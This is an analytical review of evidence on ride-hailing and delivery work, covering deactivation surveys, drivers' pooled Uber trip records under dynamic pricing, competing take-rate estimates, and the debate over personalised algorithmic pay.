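Both surveys asked whether workers had ever been deactivated, so the results also depend on how long respondents had worked. A driver with a 15% chance of being deactivated in any one year, for example, would have about a 52% chance of being deactivated at least once in four and a half years. The deactivated drivers in California had worked for Uber for four and a half years on average, whereas Texans needed only one month's experience to take part.

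The definition of deactivation matters just as much, because Rideshare Drivers United counts temporary lockouts and Uber does not. In California, 40% of the deactivated Uber drivers had been removed permanently. Even if every deactivated driver in the survey had worked for Uber, those removed permanently would make up only 26% of all respondents.

Survey answers about how platforms treat deactivated workers also depend on how the question is worded. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports on a survey of 341 deactivated drivers by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance and a legal defence group. More than two-thirds said they got no notice before losing access. In California, 30% of deactivated drivers said they never got a reason. A driver who is locked out without notice and given a reason an hour later would count towards the first figure but not the second.

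| What workers reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ever deactivated, temporarily or permanently | 66% | 810 California drivers, Rideshare Drivers United |
| Permanently removed by Uber | At most 26% | The same 810 drivers |
| Deactivated at least once | 31% | 127 Texas drivers and couriers, Human Rights Watch |
| Fearful or very fearful of deactivation | 51% | The same 127 workers |
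| No reason given | 30% | Deactivated drivers in the California survey |
| No notice before losing access | More than two-thirds | 341 deactivated New York drivers, Wishnia |

The New York survey covered only deactivated drivers, so it can't provide a deactivation rate. Neither can *Driven Out By AI*, from the Action Center on Race and the Economy, which surveyed 727 American drivers whom ride-hailing companies had deactivated in the previous five years. Such surveys are more useful for learning what happens after deactivation, such as how appeals work.

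Surveys can still give a distorted picture of appeals. Nearly half of the deactivated Texans said the platform eventually cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. But that is fewer than 20 people, and workers who got their accounts back were easier to find at an airport or restaurant than those who didn't. In California, only 10% of deactivated Uber drivers said they had appealed successfully. Some of the others may have regained access without an appeal, for instance when a temporary lockout ended.

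The reasons for deactivation are also uncertain. The California report's summary gives customer complaints as the reason for 42% of deactivated drivers, but its detailed findings apply that figure only to drivers who could point to an explanation, which would make it about 29% of all those deactivated. Bienasz reports in Entrepreneur magazine that Uber says drivers most often lose access because of problems with background checks. The survey and Uber could both be right if drivers who thought a complaint was false were more eager to answer the survey than those who had to wait for a background check.

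In the California survey, 69% of drivers of colour had been deactivated, compared with 57% of white drivers. Comparing groups within a survey is usually safer than relying on its overall rate, because the same recruitment problems affect both groups, but here they may have done so unequally, since Chinese and Yemeni community organisations helped distribute the questionnaire. The difference is a good reason to examine platforms' records by race, though the survey alone is not enough to show that the companies treated similar drivers differently.

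### Valuing flexibility and distrusting the algorithm

Many workers who like gig work also find its pay system opaque. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, 78% of people who had done gig work rated it positively, and 52% had a poor understanding of how the companies set their pay. These add up to 130%, so leaving aside sampling error, between 30% and 52% must have given both answers.

The two answers concern different parts of the job. Flexibility mainly means choosing when to log in, and 49% of people who had done the work in the past year said control over their schedule was a major reason for doing it. The algorithm matters most after they log in, when it determines which jobs they see and what those jobs pay. A father can stop work to collect his children from school, which a warehouse shift wouldn't let him do, even if he suspects that the app is sending him poor offers. Many of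 the drivers Cameron interviewed made the same comparison.

Workers also differ in how much they need the money. Of those who had done gig work in the past year, 58% said the income was essential or important for meeting basic needs. Anderson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these workers and the rest in how often they cited flexible hours as a major reason for doing gig work. But workers who need the money can't log off as easily when offers are poor. In New York, workers who depended on platforms for their main income were especially concerned about biased ratings.

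A platform's report that workers value their freedom and an advocacy group's report that they feel controlled can both be accurate. Rachel Swaner, who wrote the New York report, told City & State that "the app is effectively the boss". Mehmet, one of the London drivers in the TUC report, compares himself to a restaurant owner, who is free to open at any hour but has to open when people want to eat.

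## What drivers' own trip records show about pay and waiting

Surveys rely on drivers to remember what they earned and how long they waited, but the platforms record both. One driver's records can show that she had a bad month, but not whether other drivers did too. Drivers have to pool their records to find that out, and they now have several ways to do it.

### Ways to pool the data

In the UK and the EU, a driver can send Uber a data subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that contributed material to the TUC report, sends these requests on behalf of drivers who sign an affidavit. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used the replies to audit Uber's pay in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They warn other researchers that getting a reply often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. A typical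 reply contained 40 to 45 files, with no trip number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time.

American researchers have used payroll-link services instead. A driver logs in to her Uber account through a company such as Argyle, which copies her trip and pay history and passes it to people she has approved. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, chose Argyle for a tool they built with a drivers' union in Colorado. They first considered putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could report what they had paid, but drivers feared that a passenger's complaint would get them deactivated, and Argyle made it unnecessary to ask passengers. To check its accuracy, one researcher ordered rides from another, who drives for Uber part-time, and the amounts matched. However, drivers have to trust another company with their records, and a court could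 still force someone to reveal who took part.

Screenshots take more work than the other methods but can preserve information those methods miss. The Colorado union's members also suspected that bonus offers were misleading. To investigate, they would have had to screenshot each offer before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving, so the team studied Uber's take rate instead.

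### British drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Binns and four colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years. They obtained records from 258 UK Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Before deciding what to measure, they showed early graphs to 15 drivers. One driver said that Uber's weekly reports used to include the price the client paid but no longer did.

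Uber had removed that price when it introduced dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Until then, the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, 20% at first and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its cut varies. It also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

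### What counts as an hour's work

Hourly pay depends on which hours count, and Uber counts fewer of them than the British courts have. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, not independent contractors. It upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available to accept a trip. Uber changed some of its practices after the ruling, but it still pays only for the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. A driver who logs in for ten hours, spends six of them on jobs and earns £210 has made £35 an hour by Uber's definition and £21 by the tribunal's.

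Binns and colleagues calculated pay both ways, for the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. The figures are adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or other costs. The last row is one rate divided by the other.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
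| Implied utilisation | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Most of the loss came from longer waits. If drivers had still spent 60% of their time on jobs, pay by the tribunal's definition would have fallen by only about 65p, to roughly £21.50. The other £2.50 or so was lost because they were on jobs for about 32 minutes of each hour instead of 36. Uber's definition excludes waiting time, so a driver who waits longer for the same trips appears to earn the same hourly rate.

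The size of the fall also depends on the measure of inflation. Binns and colleagues used the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than the more common Consumer Prices Index, so using the latter would probably give a somewhat smaller fall.

Over the whole period from 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. These averages are lower partly because they include the pandemic and apparently don't allow for inflation. In 2020, pay varied much more by the tribunal's definition than by Uber's, because drivers earned nothing while they waited in empty streets when demand was low.

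The records also show that weekly standby time has risen by more than an hour since 2022, while time on trips and on the way to pickups has stayed about the same. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Drivers at the workshop blamed Uber's recruitment, and one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Another pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have all of them out at once. However, Uber's records can overstate unpaid waiting for drivers who run several apps, because a driver waiting for an Uber job may soon get a paid one from a rival.

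### Drivers who worked through the change

An average across all drivers can change because different people are driving. Binns and colleagues therefore looked separately at 114 drivers who had records for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour by the tribunal's definition. Drivers who joined later earned more, which raised the overall average.

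The paper calls this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, although £1.45 is less than £3.14. The comparison makes sense only if the researchers didn't adjust the figures for the 114 drivers for inflation, and the paper doesn't say whether they did. If they didn't, some of the 21 drivers who appeared to gain may have lost money in real terms too.

The researchers also argue that dynamic pricing made drivers' pay more unequal. They plotted the average pay of the winners and the losers, which was similar before the change and then diverged, but this was bound to happen because they had sorted the drivers by whether their pay rose or fell. The count of 93 out of 114 is much better evidence. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours worked or years of experience. The winners had slightly higher acceptance rates, and more of their trips paid about 76% of the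 fare, but neither difference was large.

### How the average cut stayed at 25%

Uber drivers used to get 75% of each fare. Under dynamic pricing, their mean share was still 75%, but the median fell to 71%. Drivers often got only 50% to 60% of the fare, and sometimes less than half. On other trips they got more than the passenger paid, and Uber made a loss. A few such trips can keep the mean up while most trips pay drivers a smaller share than before.

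Five invented trips show how:

| Passenger pays | Driver's share | Driver gets | Uber keeps | Uber would keep at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 110% | £5.50 | −£0.50 | £1.25 |
| £10 | 80% | £8.00 | £2.00 | £2.50 |
| £20 | 71% | £14.20 | £5.80 | £5.00 |
| £30 | 62% | £18.60 | £11.40 | £7.50 |
| £50 | 52% | £26.00 | £24.00 | £12.50 |

The driver's share of the fare on the five trips has a mean of 75% and a median of 71%. Yet the driver received only £72.30 of the £115 that passengers paid, or 63%, and would have received £86.25 at a fixed 75%. The mean is higher than 63% because it gives the £5 trip, on which Uber lost 50p, the same weight as the £50 trip, on which Uber made £24.

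Binns and colleagues found that Uber took larger cuts on trips with higher fares. In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), Binns went further, saying that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The chart behind this claim groups trips by the size of Uber's cut, which can make higher fares appear linked to lower pay even when the two are unrelated. Suppose that passengers pay either £10 or £20 for similar trips and drivers get either £8 or £9, with no connection between the two. Uber's cut is smallest when the passenger pays £10 and the driver gets £9, and largest when the passenger pays £20 and the driver gets £8. Sorting these trips by Uber's cut would therefore group high fares with low pay. Grouping them by fare would be a better test.

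For each hour on a trip, the amount Uber had left after paying drivers rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber has to pay for its staff, infrastructure and overheads out of this money, so it isn't profit. The paper doesn't say whether the figures allow for inflation, which was high in those years.

Binns and colleagues attribute the increase to Uber's larger cut of expensive trips, but that may explain only part of it. Drivers earned £35.91 an hour by Uber's definition in the year after the change. Adding Uber's £11.70 gives £47.61, of which Uber's share is about 25%, no larger than its old commission. This check is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and somewhat different payments, but it suggests that higher fares account for much of the 38% increase.

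### Whether drivers could still predict their pay

Experienced drivers have a sense of what a trip at a given time and place will pay. To test whether dynamic pricing made that knowledge useless, Binns and colleagues trained a linear regression model on trips from one year and used it to predict pay in another. The model used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance, duration, time of day and whether it involved an airport. Drivers know less, so the researchers treat the model's accuracy as an upper limit on how well a driver could predict pay.

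They scored the predictions with R², which compares the model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average pay for every trip:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
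| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The model trained on 2022 data failed completely at predicting pay in 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived. But the model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 very well, so pay could again be learned from the previous year's data. Binns and colleagues accept that drivers may gradually rebuild their knowledge, though the change would have disrupted anyone whose working pattern relied on the old rules. Pay was also not noticeably more random within 2023 than within 2022, as models trained and tested on the same year scored 0.86 in both.

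The last two rows weaken the paper's conclusion that old knowledge stopped working. A model trained on trips from 2017, long before dynamic pricing, predicted 2023 fairly well, and one trained on 2019 predicted 2024 almost as well as a model trained on 2023. If Uber had replaced the old pattern entirely, these models should have predicted poorly too.

A score of −54 means the model's squared errors were 55 times as large as those from always guessing the average. Errors of that size could come from a change in the data as well as a change in pay. Uber altered the meaning of its "original fare" field in February 2022 and apparently changed it back a year later. The paper doesn't list all of the model's variables, so we can't tell whether the model used this field. The test is good evidence that something changed sharply between 2022 and 2023, but weak evidence of how much harder drivers found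 it to judge a trip.

A model of trip pay can have a high R² and still be off by several pounds on individual trips. Long trips pay more than short ones, and a model can achieve a high R² by capturing that difference, even if it predicts poorly how pay varies between trips of the same length.

### Volunteers, missing data and Uber's reply

Because of the change to the fare field, take-rate data are also missing for the whole year before dynamic pricing. This matters less than it might, because Uber had charged a fixed 25% commission until then. But the surplus figures compare dynamic pricing with a period that ended a year earlier and included the pandemic.

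The 258 drivers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK. All of them volunteered, and drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to ask for their data. The pay figures come from Uber's own systems, so they don't depend on drivers' memories. Of the volunteers, 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of all private-hire drivers licensed in London, although an older study with access to Uber's records put the share among Uber drivers at 52%.

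Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. If Uber had kept its fixed commission but recruited just as many new drivers, waiting times would probably have risen anyway.

Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures and called some of its claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also said that the percentage it keeps, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years. That agrees with the audit, in which the mean stayed at 25%. The university's announcement left out the mean and reported a rise from 25% to 29%, but both can be true because the 29% is a median.

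Uber also calculates its share differently. In the weekly breakdown that its British drivers have been able to see since around the end of 2024, Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party charges such as tolls before showing what it kept. If a £20 trip has a £3 discount and the driver gets £14, the Oxford method gives Uber £6, while Uber's breakdown would show £3. Binns and colleagues ignore the discount because, they argue, Uber chose to offer it and the full price is what Uber thinks the trip is worth.

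In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop in* (2025), Uber said its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before. That total can rise because more people are driving, or driving for longer, so the increase doesn't disprove the finding about hourly pay. Worker Info Exchange's headline estimate, that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, is also weak because it relies on a rise in Uber's worldwide commission from 20% to 30%, which the British trip records don't show.

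### FairFare and the Colorado law

Calacci and colleagues released FairFare in 2023. The team includes several of the researchers behind the Reddit counts. Their partner union recruited 45 drivers through email, WhatsApp and visits to the local airport, and these drivers' accounts provided records of 76,625 Uber rides from 2017 to 2024. The researchers left out Lyft because its data in Argyle didn't include what riders paid.

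The average ride cost $24.71, including a $2.82 tip. Uber charged a fee of $7.44, and the driver's base pay was $13.60. Calacci and colleagues report an average take rate of 30%, which they define as Uber's fee divided by the price without the tip. That formula gives 34% when applied to these averages (7.44 ÷ 21.89). The two figures probably differ because the 30% is another average of percentages instead of dollars.

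The 30% figure also excludes every ride on which Uber lost money. The Oxford researchers included those rides. Leaving them out can raise the average a lot. In the table of five invented trips, dropping the £5 trip would raise Uber's mean cut from 25% to about 34% without changing anybody's pay.

After the fee, base pay and tip, only 85 cents of the average price remains, far too little to insure a commercial trip. Uber's $7.44 therefore probably has to cover insurance, so the company would keep well under 30% for itself.

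Uber took a bigger cut when prices surged. Before tips, riders paid $5.39 more for a surge ride than for the average ride, and Uber's fee was $2.94 higher, so Uber kept more than half of the extra money. Uber's share of what riders paid peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24% in 2024 and then began to rise again. The fall came after upfront pricing had spread, so these records don't support the idea that upfront pricing steadily raised Uber's share. But the records cover only 45 drivers, so a change in which of them were driving could also have moved the average.

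Before seeing their results, drivers guessed on average that Uber's take rate was 55%. The actual rate for those who answered was 33%, and they said that 21% would be fair. The gap between the guess and the actual rate was awkward for a union that wanted evidence of unfair pay. Organisers found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more, more useful than the average.

The union, named as Colorado Independent Drivers United in Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could quote internal data. In October 2023 the researchers gave the union a first set of charts to use in the next legislative session. Colorado's governor signed the new bill, SB 24-75, in June 2024, and companies now have to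 show drivers both what the passenger paid and what the driver received.

It's hard to say how much FairFare contributed. Calacci and colleagues interviewed two of the union's organisers, who said the data had helped them work out what to demand and prepare for negotiations. But the organisers offered almost no criticism, and they hoped to keep working with the researchers, one of whom also works part-time for the union. The researchers can't trace any wording in the law to their data, and the law sets no limit on take rates. Their 2025 paper reported that FairFare had helped influence the bill's language and passage, but the abstract of the journal version, *FairFare* (2026), mentions only "state-level advocacy".

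### Why American take rates range from 21% to over 50%

Unions have also used a simpler source than trip records, the yearly tax summary that Uber sends each driver, which shows how much riders paid in total and how much the driver received. Drivers Union, a Washington state drivers' organisation, collected summaries from 347 drivers, covering 1.41 million trips, for *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025). The difference between the two totals grew from $4.69 a trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it made up 35% of the average fare. Drivers Union counts the whole difference as Uber's take, including the part that goes to insurance and other costs. Yearly totals also can't show how long drivers waited, but *Empty Miles* (2026) combined tax and trip data for more than 950,000 Washington trips with county records and found a large increase in the miles drivers drove without a passenger.

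New York publishes trip data, so researchers there don't need volunteers. UCLA Labor Center (2023) analysed about 50 million Uber and Lyft trips and found that the companies kept a larger share of fares in 2022 than in 2019.

The highest estimates come from Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025), a fact sheet from a workers' rights group, cites his finding that Uber's take rate rose from about 32% at the start of upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024. He later examined nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber's share had passed 50% in some cities. The drivers had requested their data from Uber and found Sherman through GigU, an app for analysing earnings. Long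 records like these can show when a driver's pay stopped following the fare, but three drivers are too few to establish a typical rate for their cities.

Uber put its share at 21% for the third quarter of 2025, half of Sherman's 42% estimate for late 2024. Insurance probably explains much of the gap. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026), which uses records from drivers who track their work with Gridwise's app, put Uber's average fee at $5.30 on a $24.62 trip, or 22%. This fee appears to leave out insurance, which Gridwise estimates takes another 21% of an average fare (Ismail, 2026, *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone*). The fee and insurance add up to about 43%, close to Sherman's estimate, so Uber's and Sherman's figures could describe much the same trips.

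However, insurance costs can change, and savings don't necessarily reach the rider. After California lowered its insurance requirements, costs per ride in the western United States fell by 20.6% in a year. Ismail reports that prices there still rose by 3.4%, and platform fees by 29.1%. A driver looking only at the share that goes to "Uber and insurance" would have missed the change.

Drivers' pay can rise even when platforms take a larger share of fares. Gridwise found that American drivers' gross pay reached $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.3% from a year earlier, even though platform fees grew faster than fares. Pay per trip was also higher than at any time since 2019. Part of the increase may come from premium rides, which grew from 14% to 20% of Uber trips in two years. The figures don't subtract vehicle costs, and drivers who install an app to track their earnings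 may be better than most at choosing trips. The workers' rights group's fact sheet shows that the average Uber driver's weekly earnings fell from $531 in 2023 to $513 in 2024, but drivers may have driven fewer hours.

In the best-known attempt to measure expenses from workers' records, Rideshare Drivers United analysed 12,000 rides by 55 California drivers. It calculated that they earned much less, $6.20 an hour after expenses, according to Calacci and colleagues. Such figures depend heavily on the cost assigned to each mile and on whether waiting counts as work.

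### Delivery workers' records

Fewer studies of this kind cover delivery work. The main example is the Shipt Calculator, a tool for people who shop and deliver through the American app Shipt. Dana Calacci, who later helped design FairFare, built it with workers' groups. Workers contributed screenshots of their pay, and the tool extracted the figures and shared combined results. When Shipt introduced a new pay algorithm, it affected workers differently, and Binns and colleagues compare this with the winners and losers they found at Uber.

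Pooling pay records is especially useful when a change raises some workers' pay and lowers others'. If half the workers gain 10% and the other half lose 10%, the company can truthfully say that average pay hasn't changed, and each worker who lost money may think she had a run of bad orders. The pooled records can show that many others lost money at the same time. But screenshots of pay don't show how long anyone waited between orders, and workers can choose which screenshots to send.

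In Seattle, the five largest delivery companies had to submit data on every covered worker and every offer from January 2024 to June 2025. The city used the data to calculate pay for time online and published its first report on them in April 2026, as described in the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research*. The data all date from after Seattle's minimum-pay law took effect, so they don't include what couriers earned before it.

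## Whether apps pay different workers differently for the same job

Most of the British drivers whom Binns and colleagues followed earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, but some earned more. The drivers worked at different times and places and never did the same trip, so these differences don't show that Uber tailored its offers to individuals. Testing for personalised pay requires comparing what two drivers would get for the same job at the same moment. Few people have tried this, so the debate over whether it happens rests largely on drivers' accounts, company statements and reasoning about what a platform would gain from personalising pay.

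### Dubal's argument

The law professor Veena Dubal (2023) gave the practice its name in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. "Discrimination" here means different pay for the same work, whether or not race or sex is involved. She writes that the practice lets companies "personalize and differentiate wages for workers in ways unknown to them" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy*). The aim is to get workers to behave as the company wants, perhaps for as little as the system calculates they will accept. The pay formulas keep changing, and they use location, supply, demand and each worker's behaviour.

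Dubal analyzed the law and interviewed gig workers. She concludes that Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that kept California's app drivers independent contractors, turned their work into gambling. A driver logs in without knowing what the app will pay and gets no explanation of the amount. *The House Always Wins*, a shorter version of her argument, describes a driver called Domingo who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. His fares were too low to live on, so he relied on bonuses. But the offers changed every week, and in some weeks his friends got one and he didn't.

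A friend who did the same 96 trips without a bonus offer would have earned $100 less, or about $1.04 less per trip. If Domingo was right about his friends, this is a clearer case of unequal pay than most examples involving fares, because the app sends each bonus offer to a particular driver. It is less clear why Uber left him out in some weeks. The company may have predicted that he would drive anyway, or it may have picked drivers at random.

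Dubal objects to more than low pay. In Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions*, she says the companies' core motivations are to control workers and keep their wages uncertain. On this view, a bonus that keeps a tired driver on the road is a problem even in a week when he earns more than his friends. The economist Kala (2025) defines algorithmic wage discrimination more narrowly, as paying individuals different hourly wages for the same task because of preferences an algorithm has inferred. Kala compares it to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer will pay.

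### What a platform could gain

A platform buys labour, so it gains by paying each driver the least that driver will accept. Suppose three riders each pay $20 for similar trips and three drivers are available. Driver A will accept $8 or more for a trip, driver B $10 or more, and driver C $15 or more.

| What the platform offers | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C | Total pay | Left for the platform |
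|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 to everyone | $15 | $15 | $15 | $45 | $15 |
| $10 to everyone | $10 | $10 | Declines | $20 | $20 |
| The lowest amount each will accept | $8 | $10 | $15 | $33 | $27 |

If the platform has to offer everyone the same amount, it earns the most by offering $10, but one rider goes without a car. Tailored offers fill all three trips and earn the platform $7 more. A is paid $2 less, and C gets a trip that pays just enough to be worth taking. Average pay per trip rises from $10 to $11, so a rise in average pay is not evidence against tailoring.

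A platform that has to avoid leaving riders stranded might have to offer every driver $15. Compared with that rate, tailored offers pay driver A $7 less and driver B $5 less. The driver willing to work for the least loses the most. That may be someone with rent due tomorrow, or someone who was about to drive home in that direction anyway.

The platform has to estimate these amounts from drivers' decisions to log in, wait, and accept or refuse trips. Accepting a $9 trip suggests that a driver would have worked for $9 or less that evening. But the estimate will sometimes be too low, and each refusal keeps a rider waiting. Competition also limits how little the platform can offer. If driver A can get $10 from Lyft, an $8 offer from Uber will fail. Drivers who suspect that refusals raise their future offers may also refuse more often, which makes their refusals less reliable evidence of the lowest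 pay they would accept.

A platform could reach the same result without knowing anything about the individual drivers. If it showed all three an $8 offer and raised the amount whenever nobody accepted, A would take a trip at $8, B one at $10 and C one at $15, unless they held out for more. These payments match the last row of the table, even though everyone saw the same offers at the same time. Unequal pay for similar trips therefore doesn't by itself show that an app personalises pay.

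### Four reasons why offers differ

Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille, France, from 2015 to 2019, told Swissinfo in *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'* that he saw others making more money than he did, even when he worked eight or ten hours. He also said that high prices drew drivers to areas where demand had vanished by the time they arrived, and that drivers who rejected too many rides got fewer offers. Only his belief about rejected rides concerns how the app treats individual drivers, since vanished surges depend on timing and location. He stopped driving before Uber introduced the pay system that European drivers are now fighting in court, so some other difference, such as hours, areas, bonuses or dispatch, probably explains at least part of the earnings gap.

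| Pay varies by | Example | What a comparison of drivers would find |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A surge ends between two requests | The difference disappears if both offers arrive at the same moment |
| Place | Uber's rate cards differ on either side of a New Jersey motorway | The difference disappears if both drivers wait at the same spot |
| Random experiment | The company tries a new formula on half its drivers | The difference lasts as long as the trial, but has nothing to do with the drivers' past behaviour |
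| Person | The app offers less to drivers who have accepted low offers before | The difference depends on a driver's record and changes when the record does |

Pay is personalised only if it depends on who the worker is. A random experiment can look the same to drivers, because one driver may see lower offers than a colleague for weeks. If a company tests a pay formula on a randomly chosen half of its drivers, about half of all pairs of drivers will be split between the two groups. Uber warns that it may test pricing, so two drivers who find a steady difference in their offers have not yet ruled out an experiment.

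Some personalised pay is public. Uber now gives Gold drivers an extra 5% on most rides, which adds 60 cents to a $12 trip and can make two otherwise identical offers differ. The dispute is over undisclosed tailoring of pay based on data about the individual driver.

Uber has come closer to saying that it tailors pay to individual drivers. In 2022, its spokesman gave The Markup a list of factors behind upfront pay that included nothing about the driver, but he didn't respond when asked whether the list was complete. In a 2024 call with investors that Binns and colleagues quote, Uber's chief executive said the company had moved from flat rates for time and distance to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". He said it would focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour.

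Uber's remark to investors about "the right price to the right driver" is the best public evidence that the company wanted to personalise pay. Part of the remark could refer to sending airport runs to drivers who like them, which might suit everyone, but matching alone is hard to square with the mention of price. The remark can't show how far Uber went or whether drivers lost by it. Binns and colleagues also list the probability that the driver will cancel among the factors in Uber's dynamic pricing in Britain. This would make pay personal if Uber calculated the probability from the individual driver's record, but not if it used only the type of trip.

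### Drivers who compared their screens

In the spring of 2023, two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room and filmed the results for The Rideshare Guy's YouTube channel. According to WFDD (2023), a public radio station, the app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more, and they could only guess why. Dubal took it as an example of the practice her paper describes.

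The brothers sat together, which removed most of the difference in distance to the pickup. Their offers could still differ in timing, and surge can change between one screen loading and the next. Uber may also have put them in different test groups, or treated them differently because of their tiers or vehicles. They were only one pair, and a difference on a few jobs means little because one offer will be higher unless the two match to the cent.

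Repeating the comparison would help rule out small differences in timing as the explanation. If chance decided which brother got the better offer each time, the same brother would come out ahead on ten jobs in a row only once in 512 attempts. Such a run could still be explained by a difference in tier or test group, which would favour the same brother every time.

Comparing offers among more drivers would also make a test more informative. *Algorithmic wage discrimination*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites a September 2024 video for which More Perfect Union, a media organisation, put seven Uber drivers in one room. Seven drivers make 21 pairs for any job they all see, but the pairs are not independent, since one driver in an unusual test group would produce a difference in six of them. Trip Radar requests are better suited to a test than Exclusive requests, because a second driver may see an Exclusive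 request only after the first has refused it and the price has changed.

In a larger comparison, volunteers for Consumer Reports booked identical rides at roughly the same time and found dramatic differences in price, which the organisation argues supply and demand can't fully explain. Uber replied that the cause might be as small as marketplace conditions at "that exact moment", according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*. On its page about riders' prices, Uber also mentions imprecise GPS, the availability of drivers, and promotions, for which it may use personal data. It says it doesn't use race, gender, battery level or phone model. Uber sets riders' prices separately from drivers' pay, so the test can't show whether drivers' offers differ in the same way, though the same design would work well for testing them.

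The most convincing test would change drivers' behaviour and measure the effect on their offers. Researchers could recruit 200 drivers in the same city and tier, and randomly assign about half to refuse every offer below a set rate per mile for a month. Random assignment would spread Uber's own test groups about evenly between the two halves. If the drivers who refused low offers later saw better offers than the others for the same Trip Radar jobs, that would support the British courier Claude's theory that the app learns what each worker will take, at least for ride-hailing. The researchers would need to track tiers, which refusals can change, and compensate drivers for the fares they gave up.

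The British drivers whose pay held up under dynamic pricing had slightly higher acceptance rates than the rest, which is weak evidence against Claude's theory. If Uber had mainly been cutting offers to people who accept anything, the drivers whose pay held up would more likely have had lower rates. But drivers who accept more also wait less, and drivers who get good offers have more reason to accept them.

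### Two studies that a trade article combined

In *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, a July 2026 article in a magazine for personnel managers, Sellers (2026) claimed that two research teams had documented how algorithmic pay finds the minimum a worker will accept. The article was referring to Len Sherman's study of three American drivers and the Oxford audit by Binns and colleagues. Neither study compared offers to different drivers for the same job.

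One of Sherman's analyses covers 100 trips by one driver in the same vehicle on the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating expenses that Uber reported for these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50.00. These expenses were higher when the rider paid more and when the driver earned less, and the day, time and type of service did not explain the variation. Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers" rather than risk.

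Much of this pattern could be simple arithmetic. If Uber divides a rider's payment into the driver's pay, its own fee and these expenses, then a higher fare or lower pay leaves more money for the fee and expenses. Suppose a rider pays $100 and Uber's fee is $20. If the driver gets $50, expenses must be $30, and if the driver gets $40, expenses must be $40. The finding is still awkward for Uber, because the cost of insuring the same car over the same road shouldn't depend on what the driver earned. It is a good reason to distrust take rates that leave out "insurance", including Uber's own figure of 21%. But the comparison includes only one driver, so it can't show that another driver would have got a different offer.

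### The claim in Amsterdam

WIE International, Worker Info Exchange's Dutch foundation, sued Uber at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026. It had sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 demanding that it stop using dynamic pay, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The claim, summarized in the court's register in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers any driver who has completed an Uber trip in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania since 1 December 2020.

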